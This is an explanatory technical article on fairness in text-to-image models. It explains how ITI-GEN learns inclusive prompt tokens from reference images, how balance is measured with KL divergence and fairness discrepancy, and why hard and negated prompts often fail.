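# Learned prompt tokens for fair text-to-image generation: ITI-GEN and its successors

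## How a text prompt controls an image model, and how balance is measured

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Prompts leave out many details. For example, "a headshot of a person" doesn't specify the person's age or skin tone, or whether they wear glasses. The model fills these gaps from patterns in its training images, and the resulting pictures tend to show some kinds of people often and others hardly ever.

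In *ITI-GEN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the prompt "a headshot of a person" many times through Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. About 92% of the people in the images had no eyeglasses and about 8% had them. Researchers in this field call eyeglasses an attribute and call "with" and "without" its two categories. They call the text before anyone adds to it the base prompt.

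Retraining the model on balanced images is one remedy, but it is expensive. Asking for an attribute such as glasses in the prompt is easy, but it works only for some attributes. ITI-GEN leaves the model unchanged and appends a few learned vectors, called inclusive tokens, to the base prompt. Later methods repair these tokens or replace them. This section explains where in the model a prompt acts and what researchers count as "balanced".

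### From prompt to picture

What follows describes Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model on which much of the work on inclusive tokens rests.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of 768 numbers. The lookup table covers a fixed vocabulary, but no later stage checks that a vector came from the table. ITI-GEN can therefore add its inclusive tokens, three vectors of 768 numbers that correspond to no dictionary word, after the vectors of the base prompt.

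The row of vectors then goes into the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of neural networks that map text and images into the same vector space. Its developers trained the two networks together so that an image and a fitting caption have vectors close to each other. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The text encoder computes each token's output from that token and the ones before it, so the same appended vector can produce different outputs after "a headshot of a person" and "a headshot of a doctor".

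The picture starts as random noise in a compressed form. A network called the denoiser removes some of the noise at each step, typically over 50 steps, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so two prompts run with the same seed start from the same noise, which makes their pictures comparable.

At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with a second text that is empty by default. Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, a re-run of the ITI-GEN experiments at the University of Amsterdam, write the combined result as

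f(x, t, c̄) + λ · [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, c̄)]

Here x is the noisy image, t the step, c the encoded prompt and c̄ the encoded second text. The scale λ is 7.5 by default, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the user enters words as the second text, they act as a negative prompt, and the image moves away from them.

The text enters the denoiser through cross-attention. At every position in the image, this mechanism computes how much weight each token gets there:

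M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the current state of the image, K from the encoded prompt, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns raw scores into weights that add up to one across the tokens. A single token's weights over all positions form its cross-attention map. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) examined many such maps in *Fair Queue*. When the prompt contains "smiling", that token's weight gathers around the mouth. They also point out that tokens affect one another's maps in two ways. Because the weights add up to one, a new token can gain weight only if others lose it. Every token also changes the half-finished image from which the next step computes its weights.

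In the same maps, the global structure of the picture, such as the outline of a head, appears in the early steps, and later steps add finer detail. Changing the prompt after step 10 of 50 can still put a smile on a face, but the face is largely in place by then, so a fault in the first steps is hard to undo.

Some newer models use a text encoder called T5 where Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, and some replace the U-Net, the older denoiser design, with a transformer. In their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) find that old and new models share the same three-part design: a text encoder, a generating network and a compressed image space. Learned tokens do not necessarily carry over from one model to another, however. As Gallo Fernández and colleagues note, the image model has to be compatible with the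 encoder the tokens were trained for.

### Equal shares as the target

In this line of work, a model is fair with respect to an attribute if it produces each of its categories equally often. For example, half the headshots should have glasses, or a sixth should show each of six skin tones.

Aiming for equal shares is a choice, and for eyeglasses it is hard to say why half would be the right number. Smith and colleagues distinguish equal shares from two other notions of fairness: agreement with outside statistics, such as the actual make-up of a profession, and equal quality, which requires the model to draw each group equally well whatever its share. They find that researchers largely adopt a precise target without defending it, and they warn that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly. They list ITI-GEN and FairQueue among works that set a target without specifying how close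 is close enough.

ITI-GEN builds a separate prompt for each category, so the user can choose any split by deciding how often to use each prompt. If the "glasses" prompt is used in three runs out of ten, about three pictures in ten should show glasses, if the prompt works. The even split is mainly a convenient benchmark, because it requires no census data and no decision about which census to use.

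### KL divergence and fairness discrepancy

Two measures of distance from an even split recur in these papers. Let K be the number of categories and p₁, …, p_K their shares among the generated images. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from an even split is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1/K)) = Σ pᵢ ln(K·pᵢ)

For the eyeglasses example this gives

KL = 0.92 × ln 1.84 + 0.08 × ln 0.16 ≈ 0.561 − 0.147 ≈ 0.41

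Zero means perfect balance. The maximum, reached when every image falls in one category, is ln K, or about 0.693 for two categories. Zhang and colleagues report that a rival method, which appends phrases such as "irrespective of their gender", scored 0.693 for mustaches, so practically every image must have received the same label. Plain Stable Diffusion averaged 0.375 for eyeglasses over five prompts, roughly what a 90/10 split would give.

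KL is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.61 for a 92/8 split and infinity for an empty category, so the finite value of 0.693 applies only to the direction in the formula above. Teo and Cheung (2021) left KL out of their comparison of measures in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* because of this asymmetry and the trouble with empty categories.

The second measure is the fairness discrepancy, or FD. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, proposed it for an older kind of image generator. They run a classifier over the generated images and over a reference set, average the category probabilities in each, and take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of averages. Their reference set can have any shares at all. Later papers fix the reference at an even split:

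FD = √( Σ (pᵢ − 1/K)² )

For 92/8 this is √(0.42² + 0.42²), or about 0.594. The maximum is 0.707 for two categories and 0.866 for four.

With two categories, FD and KL can be converted exactly into each other. Both terms under the root in FD are equal, so the larger share is 1/2 + FD/√2, and KL can be calculated from that share. For example, an FD of 0.105 means a split of 57.4/42.6 and a KL of 0.011. Near balance, KL is roughly FD squared. With three or more categories, FD and KL can't be converted this way, because splits with the same FD can have different KL values.

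| Split | KL | FD |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| 75/25 | 0.131 | 0.354 |
| 90/10 | 0.368 | 0.566 |
| 92/8 | 0.414 | 0.594 |
| 100/0 | 0.693 | 0.707 |

KL is very flat near the middle. A value of 0.02 looks like nothing, and it is a 60/40 split.

The conversion also lets us check papers against each other. For ITI-GEN on eyeglasses, Zhang and colleagues report a KL of 0.0002, and Teo and colleagues report an FD of 0.0141 in their FairQueue experiments, which converts to the same KL. For smiling, the original KL of 0.0025 corresponds to a split of about 53.5/46.5, while FairQueue's FD of 0.124 corresponds to about 59/41. Some gap is expected because the prompts and labelling were not identical, but readers can't see it until the results are converted to the same units.

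Raw KL values for different numbers of categories are not comparable. Plain Stable Diffusion has a KL of 0.882 for gender and age together, 1.187 with eyeglasses added, and 1.406 with smiling added as well. The maximum possible KL rises faster, from ln 4 to ln 8 to ln 16, so the imbalance falls from 64% of the maximum to 57% to 51%.

Both measures also depend only on the total number of images in each category. Suppose a method makes 100 images from its "glasses" prompt and 100 from its "no glasses" prompt, but ten from each prompt match the other prompt instead. The totals are still 100 and 100, so KL and FD are both zero.

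### Who labels the images

Measuring balance requires sorting the images into categories and comparing their shares. Zhang and colleagues mostly used CLIP for the sorting. For gender, they compared each image with the texts "a headshot of a man" and "a headshot of a woman" and chose the better match. For eyeglasses, the text for people without them was "a headshot of a person", because CLIP handles "without" poorly. Where they expected CLIP to make mistakes, they used classifiers trained for the purpose, combined with human checks. FairQueue used the same mixture, and its labellers' accuracy on a set of celebrity photographs ranged from 87.4% for mustaches to 99.6% for gender.

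Those accuracies sound reassuring, but Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, show that they should not be. If a category's true share is p, and the classifier is right with probability α₀ on that category and α₁ on the other, the share it reports is on average

p·α₀ + (1 − p)(1 − α₁)

A classifier that is right 97% of the time on both categories would measure the 92/8 split as 89.5/10.5, lowering KL from 0.41 to 0.36 although the images are the same. In the authors' tests on hand-labelled images from a face generator, a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a share that was off by 5% of its true value. The error is much larger for harder attributes. With a classifier for "young" that was right 75% of the time on one category and 85% on the other, a set of photographs split 90/10 was measured as 69/31, and an exactly even set as 45/55.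 The authors recommend correcting the estimate by solving the formula for p, which requires knowing the two accuracies.

Using CLIP as the labeller is further complicated by ITI-GEN's use of CLIP to train the tokens. In at least one case, CLIP made ITI-GEN's images look less balanced than hand labelling did, although the overlap might be expected to favour the method. For ITI-GEN's mustache images, Gallo Fernández and colleagues got a KL of 0.28 with CLIP, equivalent to a split of about 86/14, and exactly zero when they labelled the same images by hand. When two methods differ only in the third decimal place of KL, the difference is probably due more to the labeller than to the methods, unless people did the labelling.

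### Measures of image quality

A balanced set of ruined pictures is no use to anybody, so most papers report quality as well.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. A lower score is read as better. The real images here are usually from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, so a low FID means that the generated images statistically resemble Flickr portraits, not necessarily that they are good. The score also depends on the number of images and other details of the set-up, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. For plain Stable Diffusion, with around 5,000 images each, the original ITI-GEN experiments gave an FID of 67.4 and the Amsterdam experiments gave 78.3.

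Text alignment is the cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between a generated image and the base prompt, and higher is better. A headshot of a smiling person should still match "a headshot of a person", and a low value suggests that the image no longer shows what the base prompt describes. In FairQueue's main comparison, the averages that Teo and colleagues report all lie between about 0.60 and 0.69, so a difference of a few hundredths is large.

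DreamSim measures how much two images differ, using features ranging from fine texture to overall content. FairQueue uses it to compare the images generated from the base prompt and the altered prompt with the same starting noise. A low value means that the person and the scene have stayed much the same. Even a perfect method would score above zero, because it has to change the attribute.

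## Hard prompts: asking for the attribute in words

The simplest way to balance an attribute is to name its categories in the prompt. To balance eyeglasses across a hundred images of "a headshot of a person", the user runs "a headshot of a person with eyeglasses" fifty times and "a headshot of a person without eyeglasses" fifty times. A prompt made entirely of ordinary words is called a hard prompt, and this method is known as hard prompt search. It needs no training or reference images, and it works even with commercial services that accept only text.

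Hard prompting needs each prompt to produce its own category, and often that doesn't happen. Image models handle the word "without" badly, and they sometimes draw what they usually draw despite a clear request for something else. Some attributes also have categories that nobody can put into words.

### Prompts that say "without"

Teo and colleagues tested hard prompts for nine attributes on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 images from each prompt, classified them, and counted how many showed the requested category. Every prompt was "A headshot of a person" followed by the words in the table.

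| Words added | Images that match | Words added for the other category | Images that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 99.8% | Female | 99.2% |
| Young | 97.8% | Old | 98.4% |
| with high cheekbones | 96.6% | with low cheekbones | 98.8% |
| with Smiling | 98.2% | with no/without Smiling | 97.8% |
| chubby | 98.2% | no chubby | 30.4% |
| with gray hair | 97.2% | without gray hair | 22.4% |
| with mustache | 90.4% | without mustache | 13.6% |
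| with pale skin | 91.3% | with no/without pale skin | 7.8% |
| with eyeglasses | 97.4% | with no/without eyeglasses | 2.4% |

When the other category has its own word, such as "Old" or "low", both prompts work nearly every time, but most negated prompts fail. Eyeglasses are the most extreme case. Glasses appear in 97.4% of the "with" images and 97.6% of the "without" images, so a user who runs the two prompts equally often gets glasses in about 97.5% of pictures. The base prompt gave about 8%, so the hard prompts produce a more lopsided split than the original, in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues report a KL of 0.371 for hard prompts on eyeglasses, which is a milder imbalance (roughly 90/10) but still far from even.

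Smiling is an exception to this pattern, and Teo and colleagues don't explain why. This is only a guess, but people may write captions that mention someone isn't smiling, while they rarely mention that someone isn't wearing glasses.

The papers also disagree about pale skin. The rates in the table imply pale skin in about 92% of an evenly sampled set, but Zhang and colleagues report a KL of 0.0028 for hard prompts on this attribute, which implies a split of about 54/46. The most likely reason is the wording, since a prompt for "dark skin" contains no negation.

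### Negation in newer models

Teo and colleagues tested two of these attributes again on Stable Diffusion 3.0, a 2024 model. The FD was 0.670 for eyeglasses and 0.580 for pale skin, or splits of about 97/3 and 91/9. The version 1.4 rates in the table give FDs of 0.672 and 0.590, so the newer model was practically no better on these two attributes.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 cover more recent models, but they test objects and scenes rather than the facial attributes in the table. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven model configurations on matched pairs of prompts, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image without a cup fails either prompt. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-dev fell from 76.3% to 42.6%, and Qwen-Image from 67.5% to 35.2%.

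Colour had the largest drop, from 85.0% to 31.3% on average. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a model that drew the cup correctly and picked its colour at random would satisfy "non-red" nine times out of ten. The score of 31.3% suggests that the word "red" makes a red object more likely even when the prompt negates it, which is also the natural reading of the eyeglasses result. Elfatairy and colleagues didn't run a control prompt that leaves the colour out, so they can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the colour such objects usually have.

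They also replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, but it gives little reason to think that a better encoder alone would solve the problem.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested six generators in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. Human raters checked images from two of them, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and still saw the negated concept in 87.3% of the images made from negated prompts. Software scored all six by estimating how strongly the concept appeared under the plain prompt and subtracting the estimate for the negated one. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means the negation made no difference. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5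 scored 0.093, against an average of 0.027 for three open models. Midjourney v7 was no better than the open models.

Those scores are probably too low, since the raters counted 6.2% of the pairs they checked as clean successes and the software counted 0.5%. The ranking of wordings is more useful. All three open models did best when the negated prompt used an opposite word, such as "dirty" for "clean", and did worse with "no" or "not". FairQueue's table shows much the same pattern, so an opposite word is a better first choice than "without" in a hard prompt.

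### Negative prompting

For eyeglasses there is no opposite word, but there is a way around the negation, which is to fill in the second text, c̄. Rearranging the guidance formula from the previous section shows how much weight the denoiser's predictions for the prompt c and for c̄ receive:

λ · f(x, t, c) − (λ − 1) · f(x, t, c̄)

With the default λ of 7.5, the step is 7.5 times the prediction for the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction for the second text. Anything the two predictions share therefore has a weight of one, and anything found only in the prediction for the second text is subtracted at a weight of 6.5.

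To get a person without glasses, Gallo Fernández and colleagues keep "a headshot of a person" as the prompt and enter "eyeglasses" as the second text. The encoder then encodes a plain noun, which it represents well, instead of a phrase with "without", and the minus sign in the formula provides the negation. The denoiser already ran twice per step, so the change adds no computation. It requires access to the second text, which the Stable Diffusion code they started from had fixed as an empty string.

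A negated prompt, which contains "no" or "without", is easy to confuse with a negative prompt, which is a second text given alongside the main prompt. A table in FairQueue lists "without" prompts under the heading "Negative Prompts", although they involve no second text.

Negative prompting works well for eyeglasses, where the KL divergence in the Amsterdam experiments fell from 0.39 to zero. Of the 40 attributes that Gallo Fernández and colleagues tried, it failed completely only on "No Beard", whose name already contains a negation. Elfatairy and colleagues object that a negative prompt doesn't show that a model can follow a negation in its instructions. This objection matters for a benchmark of language understanding, but much less for someone who wants half the headshots to have no glasses.

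### Clear requests that the model still gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues give "model misrepresentation" as another reason why hard prompts fail, meaning that the words are clear enough but the model can't draw the category well. For example, Gallo Fernández and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes failed to draw bearded women, even with negative prompting. The mustache results in FairQueue's table are mainly another failure of negation. "With mustache" had the lowest success rate of any positive prompt, 90.4%, but FairQueue's labelling was also least accurate on mustaches, at 87.4%. If its errors were similar here, it would have reported about this figure even if every picture had a mustache. By the same reasoning, the 13.6% for "without mustache" may be mostly labelling errors.

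The best evidence on this problem comes from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), which tested whether a model follows a request that contradicts a stereotype as reliably as one that agrees with it. They took stereotypes from two human-written collections for testing language models and turned each into three prompts for the same scene: a neutral one ("a mover helping with relocation"), one with the stereotypical attribute ("a man mover") and one with the opposite attribute ("a woman mover"). They generated three images per prompt and asked a vision-language model which of the two attributes, if either, each image showed. Qwen-Image drew a man for the neutral mover prompt, and it also drew a man in every image sampled for the "woman mover" prompt.

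Dai and colleagues chose the benchmark's 1,831 scenes from 4,705 candidates because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in them, so the figures describe difficult cases rather than prompts in general. They tested explicit requests on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 received only the neutral prompts, and they also leaned towards the stereotype.

| Model and scenes | Stereotype request works | Opposite request works | Opposite request yields the stereotype |
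|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, all scenes | 72.0% | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-Image, strongest default | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, no default | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, strongest default | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

"Strongest default" means that all three neutral images showed the stereotype, and "no default" means that none did. The low rates in the third row don't necessarily mean that the model ignored the request, because many of the attributes, such as being smart, are hard to see in a picture, and the judge then answers "neither". The last column is less ambiguous and shows that Stable Diffusion 3 drew the attribute that the prompt had replaced in almost half of the strongest-default cases.

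So sampling the two prompts equally doesn't balance the images. In the scenes with the strongest default, an even mix would show the stereotype in about 64% of Qwen-Image's pictures and the opposite in about 27%, compared with about 72% and 19% for Stable Diffusion 3. That is still much better than the neutral prompt, which gave the stereotype every time. The user could run the opposite prompt more often, but would first have to measure the success rates for each scene. A negative prompt such as "man" might also help, though Dai and colleagues didn't test one.

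### Ethical intervention

A looser kind of hard prompt, the "irrespective of their gender" type mentioned earlier, doesn't name a category. Bansal and colleagues proposed it in 2022 and called it "ethical intervention". The user runs the same prompt many times and relies on the model to balance the results.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the appended phrase lowered the KL divergence for gender from 0.343 to 0.143 and for age from 0.578 to 0.423, relative to no intervention. It raised the divergence for the other four attributes, including eyeglasses (from 0.375 to 0.531) and pale skin (from 0.308 to 0.644). An appended phrase that mentions glasses probably puts glasses into the picture, just as "without eyeglasses" does.

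Newer models may respond better. In one of their remedies, Dai and colleagues told a language model which stereotype each neutral prompt tends to evoke and had it rewrite the prompt. One rewrite added "regardless of gender" to the mover prompt. Across the benchmark, the average stereotype score of Qwen-Image's pictures fell from 3.39 to 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the share of images that matched the original prompt also fell, from 87.5% to 80.4%. When the language model wasn't told the stereotype, the score fell only to 3.01, and the share of matching images dropped further, to 76.4%.

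### Six skin tones and five degrees of colour

Unlike the attributes so far, skin tone in six levels has categories that a user cannot easily name. "Light skin" could reasonably cover two or three of the levels, and no common phrase separates the third from the fourth. Teo and colleagues call this underspecification, and give the example of "a woman with light hair", which leaves the exact hair colour open. They tested pale skin as a yes-or-no attribute but not the six tones, for which they found it difficult to write a reasonable prompt.

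Negative prompting doesn't help here, as Gallo Fernández and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs a term for what to avoid, and that term is missing. Even where a term exists, such as "dark skin", moving away from it leaves five other skin tone levels possible and gives no way to select a particular one.

The levels themselves come from measurement. Zhang and colleagues took their skin-tone reference images from FAIR, a set of computer-generated faces. Because the faces are synthetic, the set includes the albedo of each one, which is the colour of the skin with the effects of lighting removed. At each skin pixel they computed the Individual Typology Angle, or ITA:

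ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) · 180/π

L\* is the lightness of the colour from 0 to 100, and b\* is how far it lies towards yellow as opposed to blue. At b\* = 18, skin with L\* = 70 has an angle of 48°, and skin with L\* = 40 has an angle of −29°. The average angle over the face determines its skin type, which is one of six from very light to dark.

Generated pictures come without an albedo, so Zhang and colleagues graded them using existing recognition models and the Fitzpatrick skin types. This scale also has six levels, but they are defined by how skin reacts to the sun, so it measures colour only indirectly. They say an accurate scale for skin tone is extremely difficult to obtain. A small imbalance across six tones could therefore come from the grading.

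They chose skin tone over race because skin tone is easier to infer from pixels, although FairFace, another of their image sets, has seven race categories. They argue that race is a social concept that is neither fixed nor biological, and that skin tone varies widely among people who identify with the same race.

The race prompts in IMPLICIT-Bench come closest to testing skin tone among the newer tests, but they use racial and ethnic labels such as "a Black person" and "a White person". In the larger of its two race groups, with 428 scenes, Qwen-Image got both requests right from the same seed in 35% of cases according to one judge and 27% according to the other. Both judges also answered "neither" for more than half of the neutral images in this group, so part of the shortfall comes from the limits of what a judge can tell from a picture. These results give little evidence of whether a current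 model could draw six separate skin tones on request.

The difficulty also arises with landscapes. Zhang and colleagues divided landscape photographs into five degrees of colourfulness, using scores from 0 to 1 assigned by an automatic tool. "Colourful" and "dull" roughly describe the two ends, but the second and fourth degrees have no usual names. However, a few dozen photographs of each are easy to find.

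## ITI-GEN: learning prompt tokens from reference images

ITI-GEN learns its tokens from reference images sorted by category, which can define categories that have no name. For example, a few dozen faces sorted by skin tone show what each tone looks like. ITI-GEN measures how the images of one category differ from those of another, then looks for token vectors that make the two categories' prompts differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 40 facial attributes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using CLIP to classify the generated images. The learned tokens came closer to an even split than hard prompts on 35 of the attributes.

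### Three vectors per category

Each category gets its own three 768-number vectors. If T stands for the base prompt's vectors and S_k for the learned vectors of category k, the new prompt is

P_k = [T; S_k]

Training changes only S_k. The eyeglasses attribute has two categories, so training learns 2 × 3 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. For skin tone, which has six categories, it learns 13,824. At four bytes per number, the tokens for one category take up about 9 kilobytes.

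Later tokens don't affect earlier outputs in CLIP's text encoder, so adding vectors to the end of the prompt can't change the outputs for "a headshot of a person". The denoiser receives those outputs, followed by the outputs for the new vectors.

For several attributes at once, ITI-GEN adds the tokens together. To ask for a woman with eyeglasses, it adds the first "woman" vector to the first "eyeglasses" vector, and does the same with the second and third:

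P = [T; S_woman + S_eyeglasses]

The combined set of tokens is still three vectors long, and the order of the attributes makes no difference. The largest combination Zhang and colleagues tried was gender, skin tone and age, which gives 2 × 6 × 9 = 108 possible prompts. ITI-GEN builds all of them from 17 sets of tokens (2 + 6 + 9), or 39,168 numbers, while a separate set for every combination would take 248,832. To get balanced images, the user runs all 108 prompts equally often.

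Zhang and colleagues also tried lining up the tokens for gender and eyeglasses one after another instead of adding them. They left out the encoder's position information so that the order still wouldn't matter. The images were worse than those made by adding the tokens, and some prompts for a woman with eyeglasses failed to produce one. However, the evidence is a set of sample images without scores.

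Prompt length is a likely part of the explanation. In another experiment on gender and eyeglasses, they varied the number of vectors per category:

| Vectors per category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 55.6 | 57.3 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 67.4 |

Image quality, as measured by FID, fell with each increase in the number of vectors, but with fewer than three, the KL divergence was relatively high because the tokens often failed to produce the attribute. Three vectors per attribute is therefore a compromise. Concatenating the tokens gives six vectors for two attributes and twelve for four, which is well beyond the range in the table.

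Zhang and colleagues suspect that long token sequences cause language drift, in which a prompt loses its original meaning while training optimises it for something else.

### Why matching images directly fails

Zhang and colleagues found two problems with a seemingly simpler way to learn the tokens, which is to move each prompt's embedding in CLIP's space towards the average embedding of its reference images. The prompt picks up the overall content of the photographs instead of the one attribute that matters, and the generated images are often badly degraded.

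An example with invented numbers shows the first problem. Suppose CLIP's space had only two dimensions, and the reference images had these averages:

- eyeglasses: (0.7, 0.6)
- no eyeglasses: (0.4, 0.2)

These two vectors point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.97) because both sets of photographs show faces in similar poses and lighting. A prompt trained to match the first average would match the second almost as well.

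Subtracting one average from the other removes most of what they share:

ΔI = (0.7, 0.6) − (0.4, 0.2) = (0.3, 0.4)

ITI-GEN does the same with the embeddings of the two prompts, which gives ΔP, and compares the directions of the two differences. This is the direction alignment loss:

L_dir = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔP)

The loss is 0 when the two differences point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Suppose that partway through training the "eyeglasses" prompt is at (1.0, 0.3) and the "no eyeglasses" prompt is at (1.0, −0.1). Then ΔP is (0, 0.4), its cosine with ΔI is 0.8, and the loss is 0.2. Further training might move the prompts to (1.15, 0.2) and (0.85, −0.2). Now ΔP is (0.3, 0.4), equal to ΔI, and the loss is 0.

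Subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common. If the people with glasses also tend to be older, or to face the camera more directly, that difference stays in ΔI and can be encoded in the tokens. Teo and colleagues argue that this happens with smiling, where the two sets of photographs also differ in pose and accessories.

### What the losses leave free

The direction alignment loss depends only on the difference between two prompts, and adding the same vector v to both leaves that difference unchanged:

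(P₁ + v) − (P₂ + v) = P₁ − P₂

So the two prompts can move anywhere together without increasing this loss. In the example, let the base prompt be at (1, 0) and v be (−1, 1). The two prompts end up at (0.15, 1.2) and (−0.15, 0.8), more than 80 degrees away from the base prompt. They still differ in the right way, but they have probably stopped meaning "a headshot of a person".

ITI-GEN prevents this with a second term, the semantic consistency loss, which compares each new prompt P with the base prompt T:

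L_sem = max(0, 0.8 − cos(E(P), E(T)))

E is CLIP's text encoder. There is no penalty while the cosine is at least 0.8, which means that the prompt can be up to about 37 degrees away from the base prompt. Beyond that the penalty grows. Gallo Fernández and colleagues write the loss as a maximum over all the prompts involved, so the one farthest from the base prompt determines the penalty. The table uses this version:

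| State of the two prompts | ΔP | L_dir | Lowest cosine with base prompt | L_sem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | (0, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Aligned | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Aligned, then both shifted by (−1, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | −0.18 | 0.98 |
| Aligned, but ten times closer together | (0.03, 0.04) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The example allows embeddings of any length. If an implementation scales them all to length one, as is common with CLIP, the prompt embeddings can't all shift by an arbitrary vector, but they can still move together in many ways because the space has hundreds of dimensions.

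Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because that was the average similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between the base prompt and the hard prompts they wrote for the 40 attributes. A learned prompt can therefore move, without penalty, about as far from the base prompt as a typical phrase like "with eyeglasses" would move it. Since 0.8 is an average, some of those hard prompts would presumably be penalized too.

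Removing the semantic consistency loss made the images clearly worse with all three sources of reference images:

| Reference images | FID with the loss | FID without it |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 60.38 | 77.78 |
| FairFace (photographs of faces) | 55.10 | 64.11 |
| FAIR (synthetic faces) | 51.83 | 62.69 |

Without the loss, the tokens learned from CelebA scored worse than plain Stable Diffusion's 67.4, while those from the other two sources still scored slightly better.

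The choice of reference images also affects how ITI-GEN compares with other methods. Zhang and colleagues report an FID of 51.8 for ITI-GEN with the FAIR faces, against 62.4 for Custom Diffusion, which fine-tunes the image model on reference images, and 63.3 for a method that corrects the text embedding using the category names. With CelebA, ITI-GEN's lead over Custom Diffusion shrinks to two points.

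The last row of the earlier table shows a problem that neither loss prevents. The direction alignment loss ignores the length of ΔP, so it can be zero even when the two prompts are almost identical. Nothing in the formulas requires the prompts to differ enough to produce visible glasses on a face. How far apart they end up must depend on training details, such as learning rate and number of steps.

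Attributes with more categories have a similar problem if their image averages lie along a line, as they might for landscapes ranging from dull to colourful. Matching the directions between the averages then fixes only the order of the prompts. The prompts for the second and third degrees of colourfulness could be very close together and the fourth far away, and the loss would still be zero. If three averages form a triangle instead, matching all the directions forces the prompts into a triangle of the same shape, which fixes their relative distances. Real averages in CLIP's space won't lie exactly on a line, so the loss does constrain the spacing to some extent, but perhaps not by much.

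### The training loop

With two or more attributes, ITI-GEN trains the tokens of one attribute at a time and keeps the others fixed. Take gender and eyeglasses, which together give four prompts. When it is the turn of eyeglasses, ΔP is the difference between two averages:

ΔP = ½ [E(man, glasses) + E(woman, glasses)] − ½ [E(man, no glasses) + E(woman, no glasses)]

Each gender appears once on each side, so its effect mostly cancels out. Some of it remains because the text encoder is nonlinear and the "woman" tokens may have a different effect next to the "glasses" tokens.

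One training step goes like this:

1. Choose an attribute and take a batch of 16 of its reference images.
2. Run the images through CLIP's image encoder and average the embeddings within each category.
3. Build the prompts for all combinations of categories, run them through CLIP's text encoder, and average the results for each category of the chosen attribute.
4. For every pair of categories, compute both losses and add them up.
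5. Adjust the chosen attribute's tokens to lower the total, then move on to another attribute.

Zhang and colleagues trained the prompt tokens for 30 epochs, or passes through the reference images, with a learning rate of 0.01 and equal weight on the two losses.

Zhang and colleagues also started all the tokens as zero vectors, which can cause a problem for anyone reimplementing the method. If all tokens are zero, the two prompts are identical, so ΔP is zero and its direction is undefined. Random starting values avoid this, and they report that using them made no notable difference to image quality or training speed.

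Training slows as attributes gain categories and as more attributes are combined. Eyeglasses have one pair of categories to compare, but six skin tones have 15 and nine age groups have 36. The number of combined prompts grows much faster, from 16 with four yes-or-no attributes to 1,024 with ten. Gallo Fernández and colleagues point out that training time therefore rises exponentially with the number of attributes, even though the tokens remain small. Training each attribute separately and adding the tokens afterwards would avoid this, but then no loss would apply to the combined prompts that the user runs.

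Gallo Fernández and colleagues also found a rule in the published code that the ITI-GEN paper doesn't mention. When a batch has no images from one of the categories, there is no average to subtract, so the direction alignment loss is undefined. The code then switches to a cosine loss, which moves each category's prompts directly towards that category's images. Zhang and colleagues had rejected this direct matching.

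This hardly matters for eyeglasses, since a random batch of 16 from two equally large categories almost never lacks one of them. With six skin tones and 25 images of each, however, about a quarter of random batches would lack at least one tone, and with nine age groups, about four in five would lack at least one group. These figures are estimates from the batch size and assume that the code draws images without regard to category. If that is right, the direct loss contributes much of the training for the attributes that are hardest to put into words. An ablation with larger or evenly filled batches would show how much difference it makes.

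### Training without the image model

Training adjusts the tokens using the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in each number in the tokens would affect the loss. In ITI-GEN, this calculation runs backwards from the loss to the tokens through CLIP's text encoder, whose weights stay fixed. The image encoder only supplies embeddings for the reference images, and Stable Diffusion doesn't run until training is over.

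Textual Inversion, an earlier method that learns a new "word" for a particular object, instead trains its token to reduce the denoiser's error. Each step must backpropagate through the whole denoiser, which is the most compute-intensive part of training.

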